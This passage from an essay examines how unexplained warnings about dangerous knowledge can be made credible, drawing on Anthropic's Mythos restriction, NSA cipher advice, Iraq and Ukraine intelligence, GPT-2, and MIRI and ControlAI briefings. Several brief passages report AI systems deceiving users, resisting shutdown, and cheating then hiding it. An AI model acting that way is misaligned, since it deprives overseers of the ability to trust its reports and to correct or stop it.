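Independent evidence also suggests that the model was unusually capable. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with access to Mythos Preview, reported in April that it was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test didn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded one. The report partly answers Khlaaf, because someone outside Anthropic had now tested the model, but Anthropic still chose who could test it, which was her complaint.

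Altman's charge is harder to test, because a true warning can also be good marketing. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cited a source who said that OpenAI was finalising a similar model and would release it only to a small set of companies. This is only moderate evidence that Anthropic's restriction was more than a publicity stunt. OpenAI may have judged that its own model needed the same treatment, but a competitor might also copy a successful stunt. Nobody has shown how many attacks the restriction prevented, which would require knowing what criminals would have done with the model.

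jbash's objection about knowing whom to tell applies to selective access. The first partners were mostly large organisations, but much of the vulnerable code belonged to small groups of volunteers. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced wider access to the successor model and a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software.

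The approach also works only if the defenders are not the people who might misuse the secret. A bank can use a flaw-finding model to repair its systems without learning how to build such a model. But if the danger is a method of training AI, other AI developers are best able to evaluate it, and showing it to them gives them the method.

### Proving that a document existed

Carlini and colleagues recognised that their claims about unpatched flaws were hard to verify, so they published cryptographic commitments to some of them. A commitment uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code.

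Suppose a researcher writes ten pages on why a training method is dangerous and adds a long random number at the end. She runs the file through the hash function on 1 March and publishes only the resulting code. Nobody can recover the file from the code. Without the random number, someone who suspected that a short file read "method X is dangerous" could hash that sentence and check whether the codes matched.

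In September she publishes the file. Anyone can run it through the same function and see that the code matches the one from March. If she had changed a single comma, the code would be completely different, and no known computer could find another file with the same code. Readers can therefore be sure that the file existed in March and that she has not revised its argument since.

Anthropic published fifteen such codes in April, each 56 characters long and labelled with the kind of flaw or attack it concerned. Two were for attacks on web browsers and one was for an attack that bypassed a phone's lock screen. The company promised to replace each code with the underlying document once it completed the disclosure process, and no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

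A commitment proves that someone had a file at a certain time, but not that the file is any good. Carlini and colleagues conceded in a footnote that theirs "could be empty". A researcher with a bad argument can hash it as easily as one with a good argument, so on the day of a warning, a commitment should leave a listener about as doubtful as before.

Commitments are still useful to people who fear losing credit, as Joliot-Curie's team did in 1939. A published code would have shown who was first without a journal having to hold back a paper. Commitments can also protect against a source who tells different stories to different people. If METR and Byrne's committee each received a document in confidence, they could compare hashes to check that they had the same one.

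A dishonest source can mislead readers by choosing which commitments to open. Before a model's release, it could publish one code for a document predicting disaster and another for a document predicting none, then open only the code for the prediction that turned out right. To prevent this, a source has to label its codes in advance and promise to open all of them, as Anthropic did. Readers can then see when a code hasn't been opened and ask about it.

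A developer who had watched a source open twenty old commitments could count how many contained sound arguments, and use the count to estimate how often the source raises false alarms. Listeners normally can't do this when warnings come without reasons. But it works only if the documents eventually become safe to open. Details of a software flaw usually become safe once people have installed the patch. A general idea about how to build a dangerous AI system may never become safe, and listeners can't judge the argument in a commitment that nobody can open.

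### Proving a statement without showing why it is true

A zero-knowledge proof goes further than a commitment, because it can convince a listener that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In a standard illustration, Ann has two balls that differ only in colour, one red and one green. Bob is colour-blind and suspects that they are the same. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. When he shows them again, Ann tells him whether he swapped them.

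If the balls were identical, Ann could only guess and would be right half the time. She would get through ten rounds without a mistake about once in a thousand attempts, and through twenty rounds about once in a million. Bob becomes convinced that the balls differ but never learns which one is red.

Each correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 2, since Ann is certain to be right if the balls differ and has a 50% chance if they don't. Six correct answers give a ratio of 64, compared with 40 for a full argument that survived checking in the earlier example. Bob can rely on this result without trusting Ann's honesty or judgement, as long as he is sure that she can't see behind his back.

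Computer scientists have extended this idea to any statement that a program can check. A researcher could prove that she knows an input that crashes a program without revealing the input. The program's maker would know at once that the flaw was real but would still need the details to repair it.

Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support a warning in March 2026. Its researchers announced that a quantum computer would need much less hardware than previously estimated to break the 256-bit elliptic curves that protect bitcoin. They withheld their quantum circuits, the step-by-step instructions for the attack, but published a proof that they had a circuit of the stated size that did the central calculation correctly on randomly chosen test inputs. A sceptic could check the proof without learning how to carry out the attack.

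The proof covered only the part of the warning that a program could check. The researchers also had to make assumptions about future hardware, such as its components' error rate, to estimate how large a machine an attacker would need. Google had published those assumptions, so specialists could dispute them.

The claim "this training method is dangerous" is much harder to put into a form that a program can check. A program can confirm that a circuit gives the right answer, but there is no program that checks whether a training method will cause a catastrophe. The researcher would have to make a narrower claim, such as that she has a training method that makes a particular public model lie in at least 40% of the cases in a particular public test.

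A proof that a hidden method produces lies would leave the developer with reasonable doubts. The method might include thousands of examples of lying, in which case the result would be true but uninteresting. The developer wants to know whether an ordinary, commercially attractive method produces lies by accident, and "ordinary" has no definition that a program can apply. The researcher could reveal enough of the method to remove this doubt, but that might give away the secret.

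Zero-knowledge proofs also take a lot of computation to produce, often thousands of times as much as running the program they describe. This is manageable for a calculation that takes a minute, but infeasible at present for training a large AI model. The researcher could prove a result about a very small model, but would have to argue separately that large models behave the same way.

A proof also can't show whether the numbers that went into a calculation are genuine. Anthropic could in principle prove that the figure of 1.9 follows from a list of test scores without publishing the list, but readers would still need METR, or a similar organization, to confirm that the scores came from real tests of real models. Bostrom's example of the bomb also suggests that proving that something dangerous is possible can itself encourage people to look for it.

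### Secrecy with an end date

A researcher can also promise to publish the reasons on a fixed date. Listeners then have to trust her only until that date, when they can check the whole argument. Similar deadlines put pressure on software makers, but this one puts pressure on the person giving the warning.

Someone who is bluffing has less reason to issue a warning if everyone will be able to read the argument in six months. In the earlier example, a developer heard warnings about 30% of harmless methods, and an unexplained warning had a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose two thirds of those false alarms came from people who knew their case was weak, and that a publication date would keep all of them quiet. The rate of false alarms would fall to 10% and the ratio would rise to 9. A warning would then raise the developer's belief that a method is harmful from 5% to about 32%, instead of 14%. That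 is enough to delay a product, even though the developer has not yet seen the reasons.

This calculation overstates the benefit if most false alarms are honest mistakes, as they probably are in AI safety. A researcher who is sincerely wrong expects publication to vindicate her, so the date doesn't discourage her from raising the alarm.

A publication date can also give the developer an excuse to wait. If the reasons come out in June and the model is due in September, a sceptical developer can sensibly do nothing until June. If the model is due in March, publication comes too late to affect the release. A researcher who wants action before the publication date still needs another way to be believed.

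How long the delay should be depends on how soon somebody else would make the same discovery. If there is a 10% chance each month that another group finds it, the chance that at least one has found it after a year is 72%, and continued secrecy mostly keeps the information from people who would use it for protection. At 1% a month, the chance after a year is only 11%, and a longer delay is easier to defend. Nobody knows the real rate for dangerous ideas about training AI, so any publication date is partly a guess.

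A promise to publish is also easy to break. Anthropic let some of its deadlines for disclosing software flaws pass, probably to protect users whose software had no patch. A safety researcher who thought publication might help cause a catastrophe would have a far better excuse. She could give the document to someone else to publish on the promised date, but she would have to trust that person with a dangerous secret and give up the chance to change her mind.

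A more flexible arrangement would combine several of the substitutes. The researcher could publish a commitment to the document when she gives the warning, set a date for opening it, and agree to postpone that date only if a named outside reviewer reads the document and confirms that it is still dangerous. A listener would then know that the argument had not changed and that the researcher could not extend the secrecy alone. If the reviewer kept agreeing to postpone, the listener would again have to rely on the reviewer.

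| Substitute | What the listener learns | Whom the listener must still trust | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewer | A conclusion from someone who has seen the evidence | The reviewer, and the company that supplies the records | The company limits what the reviewer sees or publishes |
| Access for selected defenders | Partners see the danger directly, and others see how partners respond | For outsiders, the partners and whoever chose them | The list omits people who need access, or defenders could misuse the secret |
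| Cryptographic commitment | The source had a particular document on a particular date | The source, for everything in the document until it opens it | The document may be worthless or may never become safe to open |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A precisely stated claim is true | Whoever supplied the data and argues that the claim implies danger | The danger can't be stated in a form that a program can check |
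| Fixed publication date | The full reasons, but only later | The source, until the date and to keep the promise | The decision comes before the date, or publication is still dangerous when it arrives |

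## Whether trust survives repeated unexplained warnings

An outside reviewer or a promised publication date can help a researcher convince people of one warning. A researcher who expects to give many warnings also needs a good record, because people who can't see the reasons behind a warning have to judge it partly by how earlier ones turned out.

### Why a warning that works is hard to score

In the earlier calculations, the developer knew how often a researcher raised false alarms. In practice, the developer has to estimate this from past warnings. The careful researcher and the worrier both catch 90% of real dangers, but their false-alarm rates are 3% and 30%. If 5% of methods are dangerous, about six in ten of the careful researcher's warnings are true, compared with one or two in ten of the worrier's.

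| What the developer sees after ten warnings | Careful researcher | Worrier |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, if it ignored all ten | About 6 times | 1 or 2 times |
| Harm, if it heeded all ten | None | None |
| Sound arguments, if it heeded all ten and later read the reasons | About 6 | 1 or 2 |

The middle row is the problem. A developer that heeds every warning and never learns the reasons has the same experience with both researchers.

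Suppose the developer has heeded one warning and thinks the researcher is equally likely to be careful or a worrier. If the reasons stay hidden, the developer learns nothing more, and the next unexplained warning raises its estimate of the chance of danger from 5% to 22%, just short of the 25% it needs to delay a product. If the developer reads the argument behind the first warning and finds it sound, it should put the chance that the researcher is careful at 82%, and the next warning raises its estimate of danger to 37%. If it finds the argument wrong, the next warning raises that estimate to only 18%.

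The developer can still judge researchers by how often they warn. The careful researcher would object to about 7 methods in 100 and the worrier to 33, so someone who objects too readily soon becomes easy to recognise. But this works only if the developer already knows roughly how many methods are dangerous, because a careful researcher will also warn often if the technology is becoming more dangerous.

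A source's record improves fastest when people ignore its true warnings and suffer for it. If they act on the warnings and nothing bad happens, they may count each one as a false alarm and lose trust in someone who has prevented several disasters.

### The cipher the NSA helped to strengthen

The NSA has twice given influential advice on public encryption standards while keeping its reasons secret. In the 1970s, the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) chose an IBM design as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) and asked the NSA to evaluate it. IBM published the whole algorithm but not its rules for designing the S-boxes, eight tables that scramble the data and give the cipher much of its strength. IBM said the NSA's tests had found something sensitive, which the agency had asked IBM not to discuss publicly.

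Branstad, Gait and Katzke (1977), in *Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security*, reported on a meeting where outside experts examined the mathematics of DES. The experts thought the algorithm was sound, but some complained that they could not assess it fully without the design rules. Many people suspected that the NSA had planted a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that only the agency could use.

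In *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design. But the report was an unclassified summary of a classified study, so the public had to trust the committee as well.

The answer came from outside the government, in Biham and Shamir's 1990 paper *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, which described a new way to attack ciphers of this type. The attacker obtains the encrypted versions of two messages that differ in a known way. The cipher mixes the same secret key into both, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them. The attacker can then follow the difference from one S-box to the next. Some differences are more likely to come out of an S-box than others, and these patterns eventually reveal the key.

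DES scrambles each message in 16 rounds. Biham and Shamir could break an eight-round version in a few minutes on a personal computer. Their attack was faster than trying every key for any version with up to 15 rounds, but the full cipher resisted it remarkably well.

Coppersmith (1994), who had worked on DES at IBM, explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. The IBM team had known about the attack since 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. Under one of their rules, no more than 8 of the 32 pairs of inputs with a given difference could produce the same difference in the output. An attacker who predicts one S-box's output difference is therefore right at most a quarter of the time, and ten such predictions will all be right only about once in a million attempts. Even an improved attack on the full cipher needed more than 100 trillion messages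 chosen by the attacker and encrypted with the victim's key.

IBM had kept the rules secret after talking to the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers. This was a real idea hazard, and the people who kept quiet about it were honest about the S-boxes. They still spent some 17 years under suspicion, and were cleared only because academics happened to rediscover the secret, which left little reason to keep it.

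Some of the suspicion was justified. The NSA's advice strengthened DES against an attack that outsiders didn't know about, but according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the agency also convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. That left DES weak against a known attack, trying every key. Critics said that someone with enough money could build a machine to do this, and one scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built one for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days.

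The official accounts also disagree about who deserves the credit. The Senate committee wrote that the NSA had helped only indirectly with the S-boxes. But Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) quotes Dickie George, a senior NSA official who had helped to evaluate DES, as saying that the agency "had to change the S-boxes" to make them strong enough. George had spent a year assembling the history from the agency's own documents and found that different teams' notes conflicted. Outsiders have little hope of judging how good the agency's advice was when even insiders can't easily reconstruct what it was.

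### The random number generator with a back door

Encryption also needs random numbers, since anyone who can predict them can work out the keys. In June 2006, NIST approved four methods for generating them, including one from the NSA called Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC. It relies on two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Whoever chooses the points can keep a secret number that links them and use it to predict all the generator's later output from a single sample.

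Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, reconstructed how this was approved. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the method at a NIST workshop, where the point Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was essentially the public key for a random private key. He wrote that it could have been generated openly instead, but the NSA had rejected the idea and had not allowed him to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later said he hadn't seen why this mattered. When others suggested there might be a back door, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way".

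Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson publicly explained the possible back door in August 2007. NIST kept the method anyway, writing to Bruce Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) explains that NIST looked for evidence that somebody had corrupted the algorithm and found none, but made the mistake of not asking whether somebody could have.

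In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden indicated the agency had engineered the weakness. Within days, NIST advised against using Dual EC. NIST (2014) then removed it from its recommendations, citing its own evaluation and a lack of public confidence. By then, dozens of commercial software libraries included the method. Kostyuk and Landau also cite a Bloomberg report that hackers linked to the Chinese government had altered the method's settings in one company's network equipment in 2012, which let them use the back door themselves.

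The NSA has never quite admitted to the back door. According to Threatpost's *NSA Official*, agency official Michael Wertheimer called the NSA's failure to drop its support for the algorithm "regrettable" and acknowledged that this cast suspicion on its other work on standards. Reyzin (2015) and other signatories of an open letter replied that Wertheimer had never directly denied the back door. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *The strange story of “Extended Random”* (2017), wrote that outsiders investigating the agency never get absolute proof and have to look for patterns of unlikely coincidences.

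To outsiders, the NSA's advice on DES and its advice on Dual EC looked much alike. Both times the agency influenced the fixed numbers inside a standard and cited secrecy when people asked about them. But DES was not much help in judging Dual EC, even after Coppersmith had settled the questions about the S-boxes, because listeners mainly learn from a good record how a source behaves when its interests match theirs. George said the NSA wanted DES to be strong because the American government and American banks would use it. The whole world was going to use Dual EC, including people the NSA wanted to spy on, so the agency had a motive to weaken it.

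Explaining the S-boxes would have given away a powerful attack, but NIST could have replaced Q with a point that it generated openly, without learning any of the NSA's secrets. Bernstein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a legitimate reason for forbidding Johnson to discuss this. A listener who can't have the reasons can at least ask for a safeguard that makes them unnecessary, and should become much more suspicious if the source refuses one that reveals no secrets.

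### What the NSA lost and how NIST recovered

Dual EC made delegates to standards bodies more suspicious of the NSA's later proposals. From 2014 the agency tried to get the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt two new ciphers, Simon and Speck. Menn (2017) interviewed a dozen current and former delegates and read their emails for *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight*. Many cited the Snowden documents. The Israeli delegate, Orr Dunkelman, said, "I don't trust the designers." A German delegate asked how companies could rely on algorithms from a source that had compromised ISO standards a few years earlier. Even Chris Mitchell, a British delegate who supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, said that trust in American government participants was now non-existent.

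In March 2017 the Americans finally handed out a 22-page explanation of the design and dropped the weakest versions. The remaining versions then advanced by a single vote. But Ashur and Luykx complained in *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco* (2018) that many questions remained open and that the NSA had persistently refused to explain its choices. They recount in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of the Simon and Speck* that ISO rejected both ciphers in April 2018, after three and a half years of deliberation.

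The ciphers may have been good, and Schneier (2018), in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, doubted that they contained back doors. Dual EC was not the only reason for the rejection, since delegates also had ordinary objections, including that the world didn't clearly need new ciphers of this kind. But Dual EC had changed what delegates demanded. The NSA could no longer rely on its reputation for knowing more mathematics than anyone else, because that knowledge was what made it dangerous.

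NIST had approved the back door, yet it recovered within a few years. According to Kostyuk and Landau, it held a public review and decided to accept proposed changes to its standards only in writing, to keep a record of who had suggested what. It promised to name the NSA whenever the agency had helped with a design. It also increased its number of cryptographers from four to more than twelve by 2019 so that it could judge the NSA's advice for itself.

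In 2015 the NSA gave another piece of puzzling advice. It told organisations that had not yet moved to elliptic curves to avoid spending heavily on the change and to prepare for quantum-resistant algorithms instead. Kostyuk and Landau note that outsiders couldn't tell whether quantum computers or some weakness in existing methods had prompted this. NIST responded with an open search for replacements, and cryptographers from 25 countries sent 82 submissions. Some of them still distrusted NIST, but they could attack each other's algorithms in public, so they had less need to trust anyone's motives. They may also have cooperated partly because NIST had no serious rival.

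This helps to explain why so many people accepted the NSA's unexplained notice in 2026. The notice steered them towards algorithms that the agency had not designed and that outsiders had spent years trying to break. An agency with a poor record can still persuade people if following its advice gives it little opportunity to cheat.

### From Iraq to Ukraine

Lost trust can also spread to other subjects. *Security Classification of Information*, a work on American secrecy rules, warns that officials can undermine a government's credibility by claiming inside knowledge and assuring citizens that they would agree if they had it too.

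On 5 February 2003, the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. He partly explained the warning by playing intercepted conversations and showing satellite photographs, but listeners couldn't question the people behind some of the most alarming claims. The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons rested largely on one defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The American government's public summary of its intelligence had also left out much of the doubt and dissent in the classified version.

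The invasion of Iraq made it easy to check the warning that the country had weapons of mass destruction. American-led inspectors searched the country and by late 2004 had concluded that it had no stockpiles of them. If Iraq had been deterred or contained instead, people might still be arguing about whether the weapons existed.

In late 2021 the United States began telling its allies that Russia was preparing a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Britain, which had its own intelligence and close access to America's, agreed, but France and Germany doubted it. François Heisbourg, a security expert who had long advised French officials, later told The Washington Post that American intelligence was not considered naturally reliable and was thought prone to political manipulation.

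American officials knew that the intelligence failure over Iraq made their warnings about Russia harder to believe. When reporters raised Iraq on 11 February 2022, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, answered that the government had used intelligence in 2003 to start a war and was now using it to prevent one. He added that Iraq's alleged weapons could not be seen, while anyone could see the Russian troops on social media. Six days later, Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the Security Council that he was mindful of past intelligence that had not been borne out.

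The doubts had causes other than Iraq, which may not have been the main one. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde in March 2022 that French intelligence had thought an invasion would be monstrously costly and that Russia had other options. The French and Germans had seen the same troops but drawn a different conclusion about what Vladimir Putin would do with them. Their distrust also predated the failure to find Iraqi weapons. Germany's foreign minister at the time, Joschka Fischer, said publicly that he was "not convinced" days after Powell's speech. The doubters turned out to be right about Iraq, which gave them a reason to trust their own judgement again.

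The Americans responded by declassifying far more than usual. They released estimates of troop numbers and descriptions of Russian plans, but not their sources. On 3 February, when a State Department spokesman described a Russian plan to film a fake attack, Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for the evidence. The spokesman said that the declassified information was the evidence, and Lee replied that he remembered the claims about weapons in Iraq.

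Blinken's speech on 17 February gave listeners more to check. He described the steps he expected, including a manufactured pretext, theatrical emergency meetings in Moscow and then missile strikes. Putin held a televised meeting of his security council four days later and invaded on 24 February. Blinken had said in the speech that if Russia didn't invade, he would gladly accept any criticism for having been wrong. His remark illustrates the scoring problem, because a warning that deterred Putin would have looked like another American false alarm.

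Declassification didn't stop the invasion or win over Paris and Berlin beforehand. American and British officials believe it made Russia's pretexts less convincing and helped the allies agree on sanctions quickly, though they are judging their own work. It also left a record that anyone could check against events. The Americans were right about the invasion but wrong to expect Kyiv to fall within days. An ally can now reasonably trust them more about what Russia plans to do than about how a war will go. It could not have learned this if it had only been told to prepare.

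### GPT-2 and the memory of a false alarm

The best-known early case in AI is OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in February 2019. The company released a small version of the model but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right, but that AI researchers would eventually need rules about what to publish.

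Many researchers thought this was absurd. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop having babies. Others suspected a publicity stunt. jbash, who had tried the full model by the end of the year, thought it was useless for fooling anybody and that the fuss had made OpenAI look out of touch.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November 2019, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates had already built and released their own copy in August. The warning is hard to judge fairly, though most people considered the matter settled. The specific fear looks exaggerated because the model did little visible harm, but the general fear was better founded, since later models did produce fake text on an enormous scale. The visible harm would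 also have been much the same if the delay had given people useful time to prepare.

OpenAI's caution changed at least one decision. Connor Leahy, a student who had been trying to reproduce the model, planned to release his version in the summer of 2019. After long conversations with people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he decided not to, partly because he wanted AI developers to get used to trusting each other with such decisions. His copy also turned out to be weaker than the original, so he was giving up less than he had thought. Unlike someone who had only read a public announcement, Leahy had heard detailed arguments and had a chance to answer them.

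It is less clear whether the GPT-2 warning made people discount later ones. Critics of later restrictions have often cited it as a false alarm by the industry. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who had worked on GPT-2's release, later co-founded Anthropic, which was also accused of marketing when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. But banks, software companies and governments took that warning seriously, and many of them could test the model. If GPT-2 had reduced the industry's credibility, direct evidence was enough to make up for it. Nobody has studied whether people who remember GPT-2 respond differently to an AI warning that they can't test.

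Although OpenAI published its reasons for withholding a model, people still remember the episode mainly as a false alarm. A group that had also kept its reasons secret would have been even less able to defend its decision.

### Kantrowitz's case that secrecy decays

The discussion so far has assumed that the source's accuracy stays the same while listeners try to estimate it. Arthur Kantrowitz, the advocate of openness whom Bostrom quoted, argued that secrecy also makes the source worse. He made this argument in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), which was about military technology during a long peacetime rivalry.

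Science advances, in his account, by trying unexpected ideas and eliminating errors, and secrecy interferes with both. An outsider with a new idea can't easily offer it to a project they know nothing about. An insider who spots an ordinary mistake can correct it, but some errors are "cherished", meaning powerful people have staked money or prestige on them. Critics in open science can attack a cherished error in journals and at meetings, but in a secret project the argument becomes a political contest conducted in technical language.

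Kantrowitz also thought that secrecy spreads corruption. People find they can use it to hide failures or get ahead of rivals, and others copy them when they see that it works and is safe. Because this takes time, secrecy can still work well in an emergency. A new organisation, like those that American scientists set up at the start of the Second World War, brings in people whose habits come from open research and who won't tolerate these abuses. He was convinced that the results would have been quite different if the country had entered the war with a long-established system of secrecy.

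This would make the scoring problem considerably worse. Suppose a careful group goes secret and its false-alarm rate slowly rises from 3% to 10%. A warning from the group should then raise a developer's estimate of the probability of a danger from 5% to about 32%, but a developer who relies on the group's old reputation will still raise it to 61%. Both the developer and the group may fail to notice, because nobody outside the group can check its arguments.

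Kantrowitz's remedy was to leave existing secrets alone and fund separate open research on the same questions. His best example came from cryptography. Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, had objected that a handful of academics with no access to the agency's secrets might show other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz pointed out that if open research could find what foreign governments' secret programmes had missed, it could also find what America's had missed.

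His essay contains few cases and no measurements, and he admitted that researchers like him start with a strong bias towards openness. Private companies regularly develop successful products in secret, but they eventually have to sell them and find out whether they work. The NSA had existed for more than two decades when it helped with DES, and its knowledge of differential cryptanalysis was years ahead of published academic work. That is hard to reconcile with steady decay, though a larger budget could have hidden much of it.

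Kantrowitz asserted that the damage from secrecy keeps growing. If so, every secret programme eventually does more harm than good, and the people running it will be badly placed to notice when that happens. An organisation could weigh the damage against the benefits and remain secret for decades if the damage instead stayed roughly constant. Showing that it grows would require comparing similar organisations over many years, which secret organisations don't usually allow.

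## What happens when policymakers are given the full reasons

MIRI's history allows a rough comparison of secrecy with openness, because the group chose in 2018 to keep its research private and began arguing in public in 2023. The comparison is weak, since MIRI wasn't trying to influence the wider field in 2018, and both the technology and the audience had changed by 2023. But critics of secrecy assume that people are more likely to act when they hear the full reasons, and that assumption needs testing too. MIRI and ControlAI, a British campaign group, have between them presented the case for AI risk to hundreds of politicians.

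### MIRI's turn to public argument

MIRI attributed its change of strategy to events such as the release of ChatGPT, after which policymakers and others discussed extinction risk more often and more sensibly. Its stated objective was to convince major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide (MIRI, 2024). It believed nothing less would stop such systems from eventually destroying humanity.

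At the end of 2024, MIRI called the case for this strategy a lot simpler and less technical than the case for its earlier research. It argued that superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at every kind of thinking, would probably cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction if anyone built it too soon. Humanity is nowhere near ready, MIRI said, so nobody should build it. The argument may be wrong, but sharing it doesn't help anyone build a dangerous system. jbash had expected secrecy to drive donors away, but openness didn't guarantee donations either. MIRI didn't know how many of the people who had funded its research in 2019 would fund a public campaign.

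In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares expanded the argument into a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, MIRI was betting that the public had tired of cautious messages and might respond to a clear one. MIRI reported that the book reached number 7 on the New York Times nonfiction list. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) also describes an article in The Hill calling for a global halt, and a panel debate whose host, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, declared support for a treaty banning superintelligence. MIRI could evidently make its main argument to a mass audience without releasing any dangerous research, but this publicity doesn't show that any government changed a decision.

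### What Soares reported from his meetings

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares urged people who work on AI policy to say what they believe. He described a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a worry that superintelligence could wipe people out, starting in as little as three years. The guests had misjudged the official, but the story doesn't show that candour persuades people, because the official already agreed with Soares.

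Soares's other evidence came from asking people to endorse the book. Of about seven national security professionals, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. Most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would endorse it publicly. They had the reasons and apparently liked them, but lacked a motive to take a political risk. Similarly, software vendors often understood a private report of a flaw but didn't hurry to fix it.

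Soares acknowledged that choosing whom to approach had filtered his evidence. One commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* recommended the post but found it only moderately convincing for this reason, and asked for research into which messages work on which audiences.

Soares also disagreed with a friend about SB 1047, a Californian bill that, as he described it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened the bill and the governor vetoed it. The friend, who had helped draft it, thought a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares thought politicians had mistaken the bill for an attempt to protect established companies, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He admitted that the veto fitted both explanations. He later recalled thinking that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass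 but would improve the public debate, though he wasn't sure he had thought so at the time.

A critic in the comments attributed the shift in Washington opinion almost entirely to AI becoming more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff had been receptive since the summer of 2023, and that stories of AI systems cheating and then hiding it had done at least as much to persuade people as new capabilities. Both could be right, since frank arguments may work better once people can see for themselves what AI can do. If so, a researcher who had made the same arguments in 2019 would have had much less success, however open they were.

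People who accept an explanation can still draw an unwelcome conclusion from it. U.S. Vice President J.D. Vance had read *AI 2027*, a published scenario in which AI escapes human control, when an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause AI development if things were going wrong. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Soares was encouraged that Vance was discussing the real problem, but some of Soares's friends thought Vance sounded determined to race. Vance had the full argument and still had the same doubt as the developers who won't pause alone.

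### ControlAI's briefings of British lawmakers

ControlAI has explained its concerns openly to more politicians and kept better records. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez counts 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 to parliamentarians and the rest to their staff. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started.

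ControlAI asked lawmakers to support a short public statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The statement cites Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company leaders who have urged the world to take extinction risk seriously, and warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. In the briefings, lawmakers were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to. ControlAI also told them that the leading experts don't know how to prevent this behavior.

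The staff and MPs who first saw the statement predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026 more than 100 lawmakers had signed. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* counts 125 by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat in the Commons or Lords and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 48.5% of the politicians who didn't already support the campaign signed after a meeting. This is good evidence that politicians will sign a blunt warning, and that experienced insiders can be badly wrong about what is politically possible.

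The 48.5% figure is weaker evidence that the explanation persuaded lawmakers. It covers only those who met ControlAI, and lawmakers who agree to a meeting about AI are probably more interested in the subject than those who ignore the invitation. García Martínez also notes that sexualised deepfakes and the pace of AI development were making lawmakers more concerned anyway. No comparison group heard the warning without the explanation, so nobody can tell how many would have signed without it.

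An experiment could measure this, but it would have to be large. Suppose 48.5% of lawmakers sign after a full briefing and 35% would sign after hearing only that eminent experts are worried. A campaign would need about 200 lawmakers in each group, far more than ControlAI had met, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. A campaign could more easily test the effect of its invitations by contacting lawmakers in random order and comparing those already contacted with those still waiting.

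Some lawmakers may have signed because their colleagues had. García Martínez reports that support grew steadily until the campaign had 40 to 50 supporters. Those supporters then began introducing others, and each new signature took less effort. The totals fit this account, since if each of the roughly 160 meetings involved one lawmaker, a 48.5% success rate would explain only about 78 of the 125 signatures. lgonza estimates that emails from constituents produced another 5 to 10.

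ControlAI was trying to create common knowledge, and public signatures help because every lawmaker can see who else has signed. García Martínez also advises campaigners not to use arguments that others can't repeat. She is warning against telling different parties different things, but unexplained warnings are also hard to repeat persuasively. A lawmaker can repeat ControlAI's argument to a sceptical colleague, but if they have heard only an unexplained warning, they can pass on little more than their own trust in its source.

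### From signatures to laws

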